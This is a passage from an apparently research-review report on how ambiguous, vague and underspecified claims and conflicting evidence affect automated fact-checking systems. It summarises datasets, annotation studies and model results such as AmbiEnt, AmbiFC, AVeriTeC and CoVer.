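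A second test used true-or-false questions about whether a sentence may, must or cannot have a given meaning. GPT-4 answered 63% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. It also contradicted itself on 76% of the pairs of readings, agreeing that the sentence might mean either one, but also that it could only mean the first and that it could only mean the second.

The researchers also trained smaller models to predict label sets. The best one chose among the seven possible sets and picked the exact set for 43.6% of items, compared with 14.3% for random guessing. Nearly 65% of AmbiEnt items have just one correct label, so a model that always predicted a single label could have scored close to 65% by getting all of those items right. The trained model was therefore making many ordinary NLI errors as well as missing second readings.

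AmbiEnt also includes a case study on political claims, which used one of these models to flag ambiguity.

### What later studies found

The 2023 scores are out of date, but there appear to be no published label-set or disambiguation scores on AmbiEnt for the leading models of late 2026. The newest results are for an easier task, deciding whether an item is ambiguous at all.

Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, tested this with GPT-5.4 mini, a small model from OpenAI. Their method has the model find the phrases that might be ambiguous, write possible clarifications of each, and answer the question under every combination. It then measures how much the clarifications reduce the uncertainty of the answer:

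uncertainty removed by clarifying = uncertainty before − average uncertainty after

The method measures uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when only one answer is possible and, for two answers, peaks at 1 bit when they are equally likely. The vaccine post's 60/40 split gives 0.97 bits. Clarifying the post in either direction leaves one certain answer, so all 0.97 bits come from the wording. A clear claim with thin evidence may also start at 0.97 bits, but there is nothing to clarify, so none of that uncertainty comes from the wording. The method can therefore distinguish ambiguous wording from thin evidence even when the verifier's probabilities are the same. It also divides the total among the phrases to show the user which one to fix.

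On AmbiEnt, the method scored an ambiguous item higher than a clear one about 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of the other methods that Lee and colleagues tried with the same model did so between 49% and 59% of the time. Two of Google's Gemini models reached about 72% and 76% with the new method.

Asking a model directly whether a text is ambiguous has worked much less well. *Trick or Neat* (Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four open models of around 7 billion parameters each. The best accuracy on AmbiEnt was 70%, and a model that always answered "no" would have done nearly as well, since most of the items are clear. *Correct-Detect* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models on 62 ambiguous AmbiEnt items. Depending on the prompt, GPT-4o detected the ambiguity in 0% or 21% of them, and Llama 3.1 70B in 0% or 2%.

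Stronger hints in the prompt help models detect ambiguity, but they can also lead models to call clear sentences ambiguous. Shore and colleagues also tested sentences with pronouns, some clear and some ambiguous, such as "Matthew told Joshua that the client bored him". With a plain question, GPT-4o resolved 88% of the clear pronouns and noticed 23% of the ambiguous ones. When asked whether the ambiguity could be resolved, GPT-4o noticed over 99% of the ambiguous pronouns but resolved only 5% of the clear ones, because it called nearly everything ambiguous. People scored 77% and 78%. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, showed the same imbalance, with 42% and 73% on its more balanced prompt. A fact-checker who tells a verifier to watch for ambiguity should therefore expect false alarms and test the prompt on clear claims too.

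The problem also occurs in Chinese. In *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma and Qwen models often performed close to chance when asked directly about ambiguous Chinese sentences. Reasoning step by step helped in most cases. When the models translated such sentences into English, they tended to choose the more common meaning, which could make a deliberately misleading second meaning easy to miss.

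Models may nevertheless hold more information about ambiguity than their answers show. Karamolegkou and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations instead of its output, to distinguish ambiguous from unambiguous sentences. The probes were at least 90% accurate at some points in the sentence.

That figure should be read with caution because it comes from 142 variants of a single sentence, "The man saw the woman with the telescope." The variants with a telescope or binoculars were ambiguous, while those with a book or a gyroscope were not. A probe could therefore have scored well by learning which nouns name things people look through. Success on unrelated sentences would be much better evidence that the models represent ambiguity itself.

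Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, examined internal states under tighter control by training small models from scratch on recipes and children's stories in which a single invented word replaced each chosen pair of words. "Structalade" replaced both "structure" and "marmalade", which made it ambiguous. "Papango" replaced "mango" and "papaya", which made it a general term for either fruit. When the rest of the sentence indicated which original word was meant, the models' internal representations of the ambiguous words moved towards that sense, while those of the general terms hardly changed.

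This suggests that a model settles on one sense of an ambiguous word but can keep a general word's broad meaning. If large models do the same, a verifier may choose a reading before it compares the claim with the evidence. The experiment can't establish this because its models were tiny and weren't used to check claims. The researchers add that "mango" and "papaya" may be too similar for a shift between them to be visible.

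Models also often fail to act on ambiguities they can recognise. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film. Most models correctly identified 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them. But when asked to answer the questions, they nearly always did so without seeking clarification. Even the models that sought it most often did so for only about 5% of ambiguous questions.

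The word "knowing" in the title somewhat overstates the finding, since many of the models also called a large share of the clear questions ambiguous. The evidence that models fail to ask is stronger, and this failure got worse when they received retrieved passages with the question, as a verifier normally does. The exact rates may not carry over, because the tests used questions rather than claims and older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

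Some evidence suggests that newer models still tend to cover too few readings. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), a paper on ambiguous questions to databases, reports that GPT-5.4 covered all the readings of a question in 8.4% of cases at low reasoning effort and 16.0% at high effort. It attributes the remaining gap to a lack of targeted training.

### Limits of the definition

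AmbiEnt's definition makes ambiguity a property of a pair of texts. The vaccine post has the same two meanings whatever the evidence is, but it counts as ambiguous only with some evidence:

| Evidence about the four vaccines | "Not all of them protect" | "None of them protects" | Ambiguous by AmbiEnt's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two protect and two do not | Supported | Refuted | Yes |
| None protects | Supported | Supported | No |
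| All four protect | Refuted | Refuted | No |
| One protects, and nobody has tested the others | Not Enough Evidence | Refuted | Yes |

When a verifier gives a single verdict, it mostly helps if all readings of a claim lead to the same one. If every reading leads to Refuted, the verifier can report that without working out what the writer meant, and a warning about the wording would only distract people.

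The drawback of this definition is that nobody can apply it before finding the evidence, so a platform that wanted to ask writers "Do you mean all of them or some of them?" before publication would need a different test. A verdict that is correct on every reading can also become wrong on some of them later. If none of the vaccines protects today and the manufacturers make two of them effective next month, the same post will become ambiguous.

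A difference in labels is not enough to establish ambiguity. "He is six feet tall" may or may not entail "He is tall", so the pair seems to deserve two labels, but "tall" is vague rather than ambiguous because it has one meaning with no sharp boundary. Liu and colleagues discarded such items by hand, yet they kept a seemingly similar one about whether "half of all Americans" means exactly half or about half. The definition therefore still relies on human judgement to separate distinct meanings from vague ones.

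## Vague and underspecified claims

The claim "The king of Cambodia does have power" has only one meaning, but the word "power" is vague because power comes in degrees and the claim sets no minimum. Cambodia is a constitutional monarchy whose king reigns but does not govern. Two careful people could read the same encyclopedia article and give the claim opposite verdicts, depending on whether they count the king's formal role as power, without either of them misreading the sentence.

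The claim "You cannot have a skunk as a pet" is underspecified because it leaves out a detail on which the verdict depends. The law on keeping skunks is fairly easy to look up for any one country, but the claim does not name one.

One way to tell these problems apart, and to tell both from ambiguity, is to ask what the writer would have to clear up.

| Problem | Claim | Question for the writer |
|---|---|---|
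| Ambiguity | All the vaccines don't protect against the new variant. | Do you mean "not all" or "none"? |
| Vagueness | The king of Cambodia does have power. | How much power is enough? |
| Underspecification | You cannot have a skunk as a pet. | In which country? |

The writers of the vaccine and skunk claims probably had an answer in mind. The writer of the Cambodia claim may never have thought of a minimum, so a fact-checker who sets one is choosing it rather than working out what the writer meant.

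Many claims have more than one of these problems. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) discuss the sentence "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck", which one dataset of common claims labels true. They ask whether someone with $20 left after expenses counts, or someone with $100 or $1,000. It is also unclear whether the expenses include holidays. Suppose a survey finds that 35% of Americans have less than $20 left and 52% have less than $100 (both figures are invented). The survey refutes the claim if the threshold is $20 but supports it if the threshold is $100. A verifier that returns one label has in effect picked a threshold, which the user never sees. Hase and colleagues think a language model should instead respond that such a claim cannot be judged as it stands.

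### How evidence exposes a missing detail

Underspecified claims often look clear until someone finds evidence. Glockner, Staliūnaitė and colleagues (2024), in *AMBIFC*, give the example "It is illegal in Illinois to record a conversation". The evidence concerns recording people secretly, but the claim doesn't mention secrecy, so the reader has to decide whether it covers all recording or only some. Some annotators chose Refuted because open recording is legal. Others chose Neutral because they couldn't tell which kind of recording the claim was about.

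The skunk claim, from the same dataset, was paired with a sentence saying that people in Britain can legally keep skunks without a licence. Five of seven annotators chose Refuted, one chose Neutral and one chose Supported. Refuted is right if the claim means that nobody anywhere can keep a skunk, and Neutral is right if it is about another country. Supported is hard to defend on either interpretation, so at least some of the disagreement in such data is probably annotator error.

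When a claim leaves out a detail, the verdict can depend on which search result comes first. For example, the claim that pet skunks are illegal doesn't specify a country. A verifier will probably return Refuted if the top result is about Britain, where they are legal, and Supported if it is about a place that bans them. The user can't tell from either verdict which country it applies to.

Older datasets hid this problem. In NLI datasets, people usually write the hypothesis while looking at the premise, and FEVER's annotators wrote claims from Wikipedia sentences, so the two texts tend to be similarly detailed. People who post claims online haven't seen the evidence a fact-checker will later find, which is often more specific than the claim.

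Generic statements are especially prone to vagueness because they make a general point without specifying how many cases they cover or under what conditions. For example, a three-legged dog doesn't refute "dogs have four legs", and no rule sets how many exceptions would. Glockner and colleagues found many generic claims in their data. They cite experiments by Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman (2010) showing that people accept generic statements on little evidence but draw strong conclusions from them. A speaker can exploit this by defending a generic claim with a few cases while the audience believes it holds nearly everywhere.

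### How Glockner and colleagues built AmbiFC

AmbiFC (the name refers to fact-checking ambiguous claims) has 10,722 claims, all based on yes-or-no questions that people typed into a search engine. Crowdworkers turned each question into a statement, keeping as many of its words as possible. The evidence for each claim came from the Wikipedia page that contained the answer, divided into passages of up to 20 sentences.

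Two annotators read each passage, marked every sentence as supporting, refuting or neutral towards the claim, and then gave a verdict on the passage as a whole. If either chose anything but neutral, three more people annotated the same passage, giving at least five verdicts for that claim and passage. Annotators could also express doubt by marking a supporting or refuting verdict as uncertain, or a neutral passage as relevant.

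At least one annotator flagged doubt on 26,680 of the 51,369 pairs. Inter-annotator agreement on the verdict was 0.21 for these pairs, compared with 0.82 for the rest. The 0.82 is inflated because it includes thousands of passages that both initial annotators found neutral. Among unflagged pairs with five or more verdicts, agreement was 0.55.

Annotators broke the guidelines in about 3% of a sample of tasks that the researchers reviewed, so carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of their disagreement. Annotators who reached different verdicts also tended to rely on different sentences. In 15,814 highly contested pairs, where at least two annotators had chosen each verdict being compared, agreement about which sentences counted as evidence was 0.26 among all the annotators but 0.57 among those who shared a verdict. This is what one would expect if people filled in the missing detail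 differently and then looked for evidence that matched.

### Which kinds of claim divide annotators

To explain the disagreement, Glockner and colleagues examined 384 pairs, chosen to cover both rare and common combinations of verdicts. They recorded whether the evidence settled the claim explicitly or the reader had to make an inference, and classified any inference as one of six types. They then estimated how strongly each type was associated with lower agreement, controlling for the length of the texts and for words such as "not" and "all".

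| What the verdict depended on | Change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −0.65 |
| Underspecification | −0.61 |
| Probabilistic inference: what is likely but not certain | −0.56 |
| Presupposition: what the text takes for granted | −0.38 |
| Implicature | −0.30 |
| Coreference: whether two expressions refer to the same thing | −0.30 |

On this estimate, if explicit pairs averaged 0.80 agreement, otherwise similar pairs with a vague term would average 0.15, close to chance. All six effects were statistically significant. The paper gives no margins of error, so the order of the top three means little, but the gap between those three and the rest is fairly large. Negation lowered agreement by 0.22. The effect of quantity words such as "all" or "most" (+0.13) was not statistically significant.

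Together, these factors explain about 37% of the variation in agreement between pairs (R-squared = 0.367), which is a lot for a handful of linguistic categories. Some of the remaining variation is probably chance, since a few annotators can give only a rough measure of how divisive a claim is.

This correlation can't show that vague wording caused the disagreement. Vague claims may also concern harder subjects or come with poorer evidence, and the analysis didn't control for either. A better test would be to make the wording more precise, keep the evidence the same and see whether agreement rises, as Liu and colleagues did for ambiguous sentences. The 37% also may not hold for the whole dataset, because the researchers deliberately included pairs with rare combinations of verdicts.

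The categories are also open to question. One author assigned them for 364 of the 384 pairs, after a trial on the other 20 in which two people reached an agreement of 0.67. If that author could see the annotators' votes, a claim that had divided them might have seemed vaguer. Each pair also received only one category. "It is rare to have 6 wisdom teeth" was put under probabilistic inference because the evidence was only that most adults have four, but "rare" is also vague. The paper's example of vagueness, "Gibraltar coins can be used in the UK", is ambiguous by this report's definitions, because "can" has two distinct possible meanings: shops sometimes take the coins, or the law allows their use. The −0.65 therefore probably reflects some ambiguity as well.

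Even among pairs that nobody had flagged, annotators agreed less on vague and underspecified claims than the average for the whole dataset. They apparently often settled on one interpretation without realising that there were others. A system that relies on users or annotators to report unclear claims will miss many of them.

### Keir Starmer on living standards

In December 2024, British Prime Minister Sir Keir Starmer said that living standards had gone down under the last government and that people were worse off at its end than at its beginning. Full Fact's *What happened to living standards under the previous government?* (2024) found it unclear what period or measure he meant. "The last government" could mean the whole period of Conservative-led rule from 2010 or only the parliament that had just ended. Real household disposable income, perhaps the most common measure of living standards,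 had risen over both, but Full Fact added that other measures and periods could give a different result.

The claim later became a test item for an automated fact-checker. *CAAFC* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) describes a system that splits a claim into parts and uses Google's AI search mode to summarise dated evidence about them. A language model then labels each part true, false or unverifiable, and the whole claim counts as true only if every part is true.

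The search summary correctly named Starmer as the speaker and included Full Fact's doubts about the period and the measure, but it then gave figures for Canada, where economic output per person had fallen. Using this evidence, the version of the system built on Google's Gemma 3 labelled the claim true, citing the Bank of Canada as proof that people were worse off at the end of the government's term.

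The version built on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B output "unverifiable", with the explanation that the claim specified neither a period nor a measure. That is close to Full Fact's verdict, although this version also accepted the Canadian figures. But the source dataset labelled the claim true, so Eldifrawi and colleagues counted "unverifiable" as the mistake and suggested that larger models might be "over-analyzing". They counted Gemma's answer as correct, although it was based on the wrong country's economy.

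A missing date caused a similar problem with an October 2020 claim that Joe and Jill Biden's income had "increased recently". According to the retrieved evidence, their income fell from $985,000 in 2019 to about $607,000 in 2020, and rose by 7% in 2023. The GPT version labelled the claim true because of the 2023 rise, which came three years after the claim. Gemma labelled it false because of the 2020 fall. This time the dataset's label was "true", so the GPT version's verdict counted as correct even though it relied on the wrong year.

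These two anecdotes show that a verifier can lose accuracy by detecting that a detail is missing, though they don't show how often this happens. Any developer who tunes a system to score higher on such labels will be training it to guess.

A claim can sometimes be checked even if it names no measure. Starmer later told Parliament that living standards had been "at an all-time low" under the Conservatives, again without naming a measure. Full Fact's *Did living standards reach an 'all-time low' under the Conservatives?* rejected the claim because, although some measures had fallen, it found none that had reached a record low. Even when a claim names its measures, the data may be incomplete. The government's pledge to raise living standards in every part of the UK specified household income and economic output per head. Full Fact's *Are living standards improving in every part of the UK?* (2026)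 found both higher nationally than when Labour took office, but had only limited regional data on output.

### Judging whether a claim is specific enough to check

Some researchers have tried to catch these problems before the search for evidence begins. Ni, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *AFaCTA*, call a statement verifiable if it is specific enough to guide a fact-checker. They illustrate this with three versions of one claim:

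- "Birmingham is small" is not verifiable, because it gives no standard.
- "Birmingham is small, compared to London" is better, but could refer to area or population.
- "Birmingham is small in population size, compared to London" tells the fact-checker exactly which figures to look up.

AFaCTA uses a language model to apply this definition to political speeches. The model first classifies whether a sentence contains objective information. Separately, it extracts the factual part of the sentence and reasons through whether that part could be verified. Finally, it generates arguments for both sides and judges them twice, reversing their order the second time in case the order affects the result. The first two steps count for one vote each and the two final judgements for half a vote each. A sentence passes with more than 1.5 of the 3 votes.

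Ni and colleagues tested this on 816 sentences from speeches by American state governors. GPT-4's votes were unanimous on 49% of the sentences, and on those it was right 98% of the time, compared with 95% for the human experts. On the rest it was right 75% of the time, compared with 91% for the experts. GPT-4 is an old model and a current one might well do better, but the experts had trouble with the borderline cases too. Their agreement before discussion was 0.69, and most of their disagreements were about whether a sentence was specific enough, which is itself a vague standard.

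Projects also differ on which claims are too vague to check. Ni and colleagues treat "MIT is one of the best universities in the world" as verifiable, because a fact-checker could consult university rankings. In *AVERITEC*, a dataset of real claims from fact-checking organisations, Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) use "Ohio is the best state" as their example of a claim too vague to check, because it isn't clear what "best" refers to, although people publish rankings of states too.

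A test that looks only at the wording also can't detect a gap that becomes clear only from the evidence. The Illinois claim would very likely pass AFaCTA's test, since a fact-checker can tell from it exactly which state's law to read.

In *The Case for Assessing Claim Difficulty in Automatic Fact-Checking*, Singh, Das and colleagues (2021) argued for software that would predict how hard a claim is to check, but they did not build it. They named five sources of difficulty: unclear wording, relevant evidence that ranks too low in search results, evidence that software can't open or read, unreliable sources, and complicated reasoning.

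The claim "Midtown crime is up by 30 percent the last quarter", which PolitiFact rated Mostly False, doesn't specify a place or a date. A search for the sentence returned results that included an article about office leasing in Manhattan and another about stolen cars in Springfield. PolitiFact knew that the speaker was talking about Florida, but even "Midtown, Florida" could refer to several cities, and "last quarter" can't be identified without a date. A dataset that copies the sentence and the rating without this context will contain a wrong label, because nobody could refute the sentence alone and its label should be Not Enough Evidence.

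Predicting how hard claims are to check could help fact-checkers sort their work and assign easy claims to software and hard ones to people. When a claim is too hard to check automatically, Singh and colleagues suggest showing the user the key evidence without a verdict.

### What happens to claims that fail the test

AVeriTeC's annotators first tried to make vague claims more specific. If the original fact-check had investigated a more specific version, they used that one. For example, a claim that Amazon is hurting communities all over the country might become a claim that it is costing them state tax revenue. The new claim is checkable but narrower. Even if the evidence showed that Amazon had not reduced tax revenue, it might still have hurt those communities by driving their shops out of business.

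Claims that received different verdicts from annotators went through a second round, in which the last annotator could also choose the label "Claim Too Vague". The guidelines reserved this label for claims that an annotator could understand but whose intended interpretation was too uncertain. Schlichtkrull and colleagues discarded any claim that still had no agreed verdict after that round, and the published dataset has no "too vague" category. FEVER also left out claims that annotators flagged as unclear.

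Excluding vague claims makes training data cleaner and spares fact-checkers from rating statements that nobody can settle. But the excluded claims go unchecked, however many people believe them. Developers also can't tell how a verifier handles such claims if its test set has none.

A governor in AFaCTA's data called a COVID-19 vaccination plan "an un-American, outrageous breach of our federal law". The experts decided that this leaned towards unverifiable opinion, partly because the statement named no legal provision that a fact-checker could look up. A filter that works this way lets a speaker avoid scrutiny of a serious accusation by leaving out the details.

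Full Fact's treatment of the Starmer claim is a workable alternative. Full Fact stated what was missing from the claim, gave the result for the most common measure over two likely periods, and warned that other choices could change the answer. An automated verifier could do the same for the skunk claim by returning "Refuted for Britain; the claim names no country". However, the number of checks grows quickly, since two possible periods and four possible measures require eight. A verifier that runs only one of them can still report which period and measure it used.

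## Unclear, incomplete and conflicting evidence

A claim that names its place and year can still get the wrong verdict because of the evidence. The table uses an invented claim about an invented town, "Crime in Northport fell in 2025", to show four conditions that a verifier with only three labels can easily confuse.

| Condition | What the search returns | Wrong verdict it invites | What would help |
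|---|---|---|---|
| No relevant evidence | Pages about Northport's budget | Refuted, if the verifier treats silence as disproof | A different search |
| Relevant but insufficient evidence | A report that burglaries fell | Supported | Figures for other crimes |
| Ambiguous evidence | The headline "All districts did not see a fall in crime" | Refuted, although the headline may mean only that some districts saw no fall | The article under the headline |
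| Conflicting evidence | Police figures showing a fall and a household survey showing a rise | Supported or Refuted, depending on which source ranks first | A comparison of the two sources |

Not Enough Evidence is the right verdict if the search finds only the budget pages or the burglary report. It describes the police figures and the survey poorly, because they provide plenty of evidence but conflict with each other.

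### How an unclear claim spoils the search

Most systems use the words of the claim as the search query, so when a claim leaves out a detail, the search can return evidence about the wrong thing. The search for "Midtown crime", for instance, returned results about stolen cars in Springfield.

Park, Min and colleagues (2021) built the *FaVIQ* dataset around mix-ups between different readings of a question. About 26,000 of its 188,000 claims come from ambiguous questions that people had typed into Google. For example, someone who asks when a film was made might mean when it was filmed (2000) or when it was released (2001). Pairing each event with the correct year gives two true claims, and swapping the years gives two false ones that a confused person might well believe. A verifier trained on FEVER got 56% of these claims right, when guessing would get 50%. One trained on FaVIQ reached 65%,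 while people scored 93%.

Park and colleagues examined 50 of the better model's errors and traced 38% to retrieval. For the true claim that the television series *Lie to Me* ended on January 31, 2011, the search found a passage about the series that gave the start dates of two seasons but no end date, and the model returned Refuted. In another case, the model accepted the claim that the Bellagio hotel in Las Vegas opened in May 1996, but construction began that month and the hotel opened in 1998.

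These claims are more precise than the questions they are based on, so the errors show that a system can confuse related facts even when the claim distinguishes between them. A vaguer claim, such as "The Bellagio dates from 1996", would give the search even less information.

The models in that test are old, but the problem persists. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov et al., 2026) describes a claim that a vaccine candidate reduced symptomatic COVID-19 by 90%. The search found a figure of 70% from a different arm of the trial, and the verifier marked the claim as Refuted, although it was supported.

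### AVeriTeC and its fourth label

AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims from fact-checking organisations, has a separate label for claims with conflicting evidence. Schlichtkrull and colleagues had an annotator read each published fact-check and rebuild its reasoning as questions and answers, with about 2.6 questions per claim. Nearly every answer links to a web page. A question can have several answers, so the dataset can record both sides when sources disagree.

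Another annotator then gave a verdict from the claim, questions and answers alone, to test whether the evidence was sufficient. If the first annotator had relied on something in the fact-check without writing it down, the two verdicts would probably differ. When verdicts differed, as they did for about a quarter of the claims, new annotators redid the work. When a fresh team annotated 100 claims, agreement on the verdict was 0.62 on a version of kappa designed for uneven labels and 0.50 on Fleiss' kappa.

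The fourth label, "Conflicting Evidence/Cherry-picking", covers both claims on which sources legitimately disagree and technically true claims that mislead by leaving out important context. Only 6.3% of the test claims have this label, compared with 62% for Refuted.

Usmanova and colleagues report how systems now score on each label, using F1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| System | Reads evidence? | Refuted | Not Enough Evidence | Conflicting |
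|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | No | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| DistilRoBERTa, a small fine-tuned model | No | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| AIC CTU, winner of the 2025 AVeriTeC competition | Yes | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Sanctuary, the runner-up | Yes | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

The best score on the conflict label came from a model that was given no evidence and can only have learned patterns in how people word such claims. The test set probably contains fewer than 50 conflict claims, so the gap between 0.14 and 0.22 means little. The scores of zero are more informative because they mean a system found none of these claims. Both competition systems had to run on a single graphics card and take no more than a minute per claim, so stronger systems exist.

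### Bad evidence and debatable labels

In the same study, which covered four datasets, replacing retrieved evidence with human-chosen evidence raised the accuracy of two Llama models by 14 to 22 percentage points. Usmanova and colleagues then tested a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 63 AVeriTeC claims. It got 81% right with no evidence, 38% with evidence from a keyword search and 87% with the human-chosen evidence.

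Much of the 81% probably comes from memory, since the claims date from 2021 or earlier and the model may have read the fact-checks during training. The fall to 38% is still far too large to be chance, even with only 63 claims. The model did worse with poor evidence than with none, and letting it request a second search raised the figure to only 48%. Usmanova and colleagues do not break these results down by label, so it remains unclear how well a leading model recognises conflicting evidence.

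Some verdicts recorded as wrong may not be errors. Usmanova and colleagues sampled 40 of them and had two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sort them into mistakes by the model being tested, mistakes in the dataset's label, and debatable cases. Agreement was 0.55, and both annotators put 38% of the cases in the last two groups. Because two models from the same company may make similar judgments, the 0.55 doesn't indicate how much human annotators would agree.

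Many of the doubtful cases could be labelled either Refuted or Not Enough Evidence. Evidence that weakens a claim without ruling it out can seem like a refutation to one annotator and insufficient to another. About 30% of the sampled errors on ClimateFEVER, a dataset of climate claims, involved confusing these two labels, though that may be only a few cases.

One of these claims was that carbon dioxide levels were higher in some pre-industrial eras. The Wikipedia passage confirmed this but didn't address the claim's implication that today's warming is therefore natural. The dataset's label was Not Enough Evidence, and the model returned Refuted. Someone who checked only the literal statement could justify the label Supported.

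### Conflict between documents and between parts of a claim

In *CoVer*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) separate two kinds of conflict that a single label would combine. Their example is a post claiming that a new study links COVID-19 vaccines to a rise in excess deaths (deaths above the expected number). A widely shared headline presents the study as vindicating opponents of the vaccines, while the journal and epidemiologists state that it shows no causal link. This is a conflict between documents, and better sources can settle it.

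The other conflict arises after the system has split the claim into parts. The evidence may support the rise in deaths but refute the claim that vaccines caused it. Further searching won't help, because each part already has a clear verdict, but the system must still choose a verdict for the whole claim.

Suppose the post reads: "A medical journal published a study of excess deaths. The study found that they stayed high after 2020. Vaccines caused them." The attribution to the study is correct, so the first two parts are Supported, and the third is Refuted. Simple rules for combining the three verdicts give different answers:

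| Rule | Verdict on the post | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Take the lowest verdict, ranking Refuted below Not Enough Evidence and Not Enough Evidence below Supported | Refuted | A trivial slip sinks a sound claim |
| Take the majority | Supported | True details can outvote a false conclusion |
| Report the share of supported parts | 67% supported | Adding two more true details raises it to 80% |
| Return "Partly Supported" if the verdicts differ | Partly Supported | The user can't tell which part is false |

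Taking the lowest verdict follows ordinary logic, in which a statement joined by "and" is false if any part of it is false. The rule also compounds errors. If a verifier judges each part correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will accept every part of a true three-part claim 73% of the time and every part of a true six-part claim 53% of the time.

None of the rules depends on what the parts are about. A post that described the study accurately but got the journal's name wrong would also have two supported parts and one refuted part, so every rule in the table would give it the same verdict as the vaccine post. Giving the causal part more weight would distinguish the two posts, but someone has to choose the weight. Showing the user each part with its own verdict avoids that choice.

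Splitting a claim can also remove the false part. If a system divides "Deaths stayed high because of the vaccines" into "Deaths stayed high" and "People received vaccines", both parts are true, and no rule for combining them can recover the false causal claim.

### How CoVer weighs evidence

Zhang and colleagues' verifier is also called CoVer. It first puts all the evidence into a common format, keeping details such as the source. A language model then decides whether each item supports the claim, refutes it or is irrelevant. The model also scores each item from 0 to 1 on how directly it addresses the claim, how well its names, dates and numbers match, how reliable its source is, and how much factual content it has. The item's quality is the average of the four scores.

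CoVer adds up the quality scores of the supporting items and of the refuting items, and the side with the larger total wins. Suppose a journal's denial of a claim has a quality score of 0.85, and three sensational headlines supporting the claim score 0.30 each. The headlines total 0.90, so the supporting side wins.

Two later checks can correct this. CoVer discards weak items from the winning side and has the model decide whether the remaining ones entail the claim. If they do, the model then checks whether they confirm it independently or just repeat a rumour. With a minimum quality of 0.5, CoVer would discard all three headlines and the verdict would be Refuted.

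The checks protect only against wrongly accepting a claim. CoVer also treats both ties and insufficient evidence as Refuted. If three weak pieces of evidence contradicted a true claim, no later step would correct the verdict.

CoVer's results reflect this caution. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 33,686 posts from X on which users had written opposing Community Notes, the platform's crowdsourced corrections. The posts' labels came from other users' ratings of the notes, and 81.5% of the posts were labelled Refuted. Confact, the method compared with CoVer in the table, uses information about each source's credibility.

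| Method | Accuracy | Refuted posts it got right | Supported posts it got right | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering Refuted | 81.5% | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |
| CoVer | 86.0% | 97.6% | 31.4% | 64.5% |
| Confact | 82.8% | 86.5% | 65.7% | 76.1% |

CoVer has the highest accuracy but rejects more than two-thirds of the supported posts. It is not statistically significantly more accurate than Confact, which is clearly better balanced. The labels are imperfect too. In a third of the cases that two researchers examined by hand, the note writers disagreed about whether the post needed a note, for instance because it was satire.

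CoVer chose which of several competing notes to prioritise with 88.5% accuracy, compared with 78.0% for the best of four other methods allowed the same number of model calls.

The method helps less with conflict between parts of a claim, because it has no step for splitting the claim. Zhang and colleagues found that it sometimes treated evidence that an event happened as support for a false causal claim about the event. In a small trial that included a Partially Supported label, its macro F1 was 68.0, compared with 66.5 for the best competing method.

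### When nobody has published counter-evidence

A verifier can refute a claim only if someone has published evidence against it. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, argued that most false claims lack such evidence. One example is "Half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine". Before fact-checkers looked into it, no reliable source had reason to write that vaccine production would spare sharks. They refuted the claim by tracing it to a false belief that the vaccines contained squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

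Glockner and colleagues studied how PolitiFact and Snopes had refuted 75 such claims:

- In 20 cases, the evidence contradicted the claim itself.
- In 35, it undermined the claimant's reasoning, for example by showing that a tax law did not contain what the claimant said it did.
- In 14, the claim came from a source that was not credible, such as a satirical article.
- In five, the fact-checkers found no trustworthy evidence for the claim.
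- In one, they relied entirely on experts.

The 49 cases about reasoning or sources required the fact-checker to know what the claimant had relied on. A system that searches with the words of the claim can't find this information. The shark claim, for example, doesn't mention squalene. A bad argument for a claim also doesn't make the claim false, so "baseless" would often be a more exact verdict than Refuted.

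The difference between a refuted claim and an unsupported one matters when the evidence changes. Facebook removed posts claiming that COVID-19 was man-made until May 2021, when it reversed its policy because the idea of a laboratory leak had begun to attract serious attention. A verifier that treats missing support as refutation risks having to reverse its verdicts in the same way.

Datasets had included pages written after the fact-check, which hid the shortage of counter-evidence. Glockner and colleagues found such leaked evidence for about 70% of the false or misleading claims in MultiFC, a large collection of real claims. On PolitiFact claims, a classifier trained on this data gave the right verdict 59% of the time with leaked evidence and 26% without it.

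AVeriTeC was partly a response to this. Its annotators could search only for pages published before the claim, and they recorded who made the claim, which helps in tracing the reason behind it. But in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) recovered reliable publication dates for 2,232 of the answers and found that 19% of these came from pages newer than the claim. A model using all the evidence reached 84.4% accuracy, 6.3 percentage points higher than when it used only the evidence that passed their date filter. They attribute 3.1 points of the gain to hindsight. The rest arose because the filter had also removed pages they couldn't date.

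Strict filtering can leave claims without evidence. *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims (2025)* describes a search that excluded fact-checking sites and any result mentioning a fact-check. The search found no evidence for 667 PolitiFact claims, although a better query might have helped with some of them.

*Attacks by Content (2025)* argues, by contrast, that a working system should consult earlier fact-checks because misleading claims often recur. This is sensible for a product, but a test that lets the system use earlier fact-checks can't show how it would handle a new claim. Developers could report separate scores for new and repeated claims.

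### Whether conflict needs its own label

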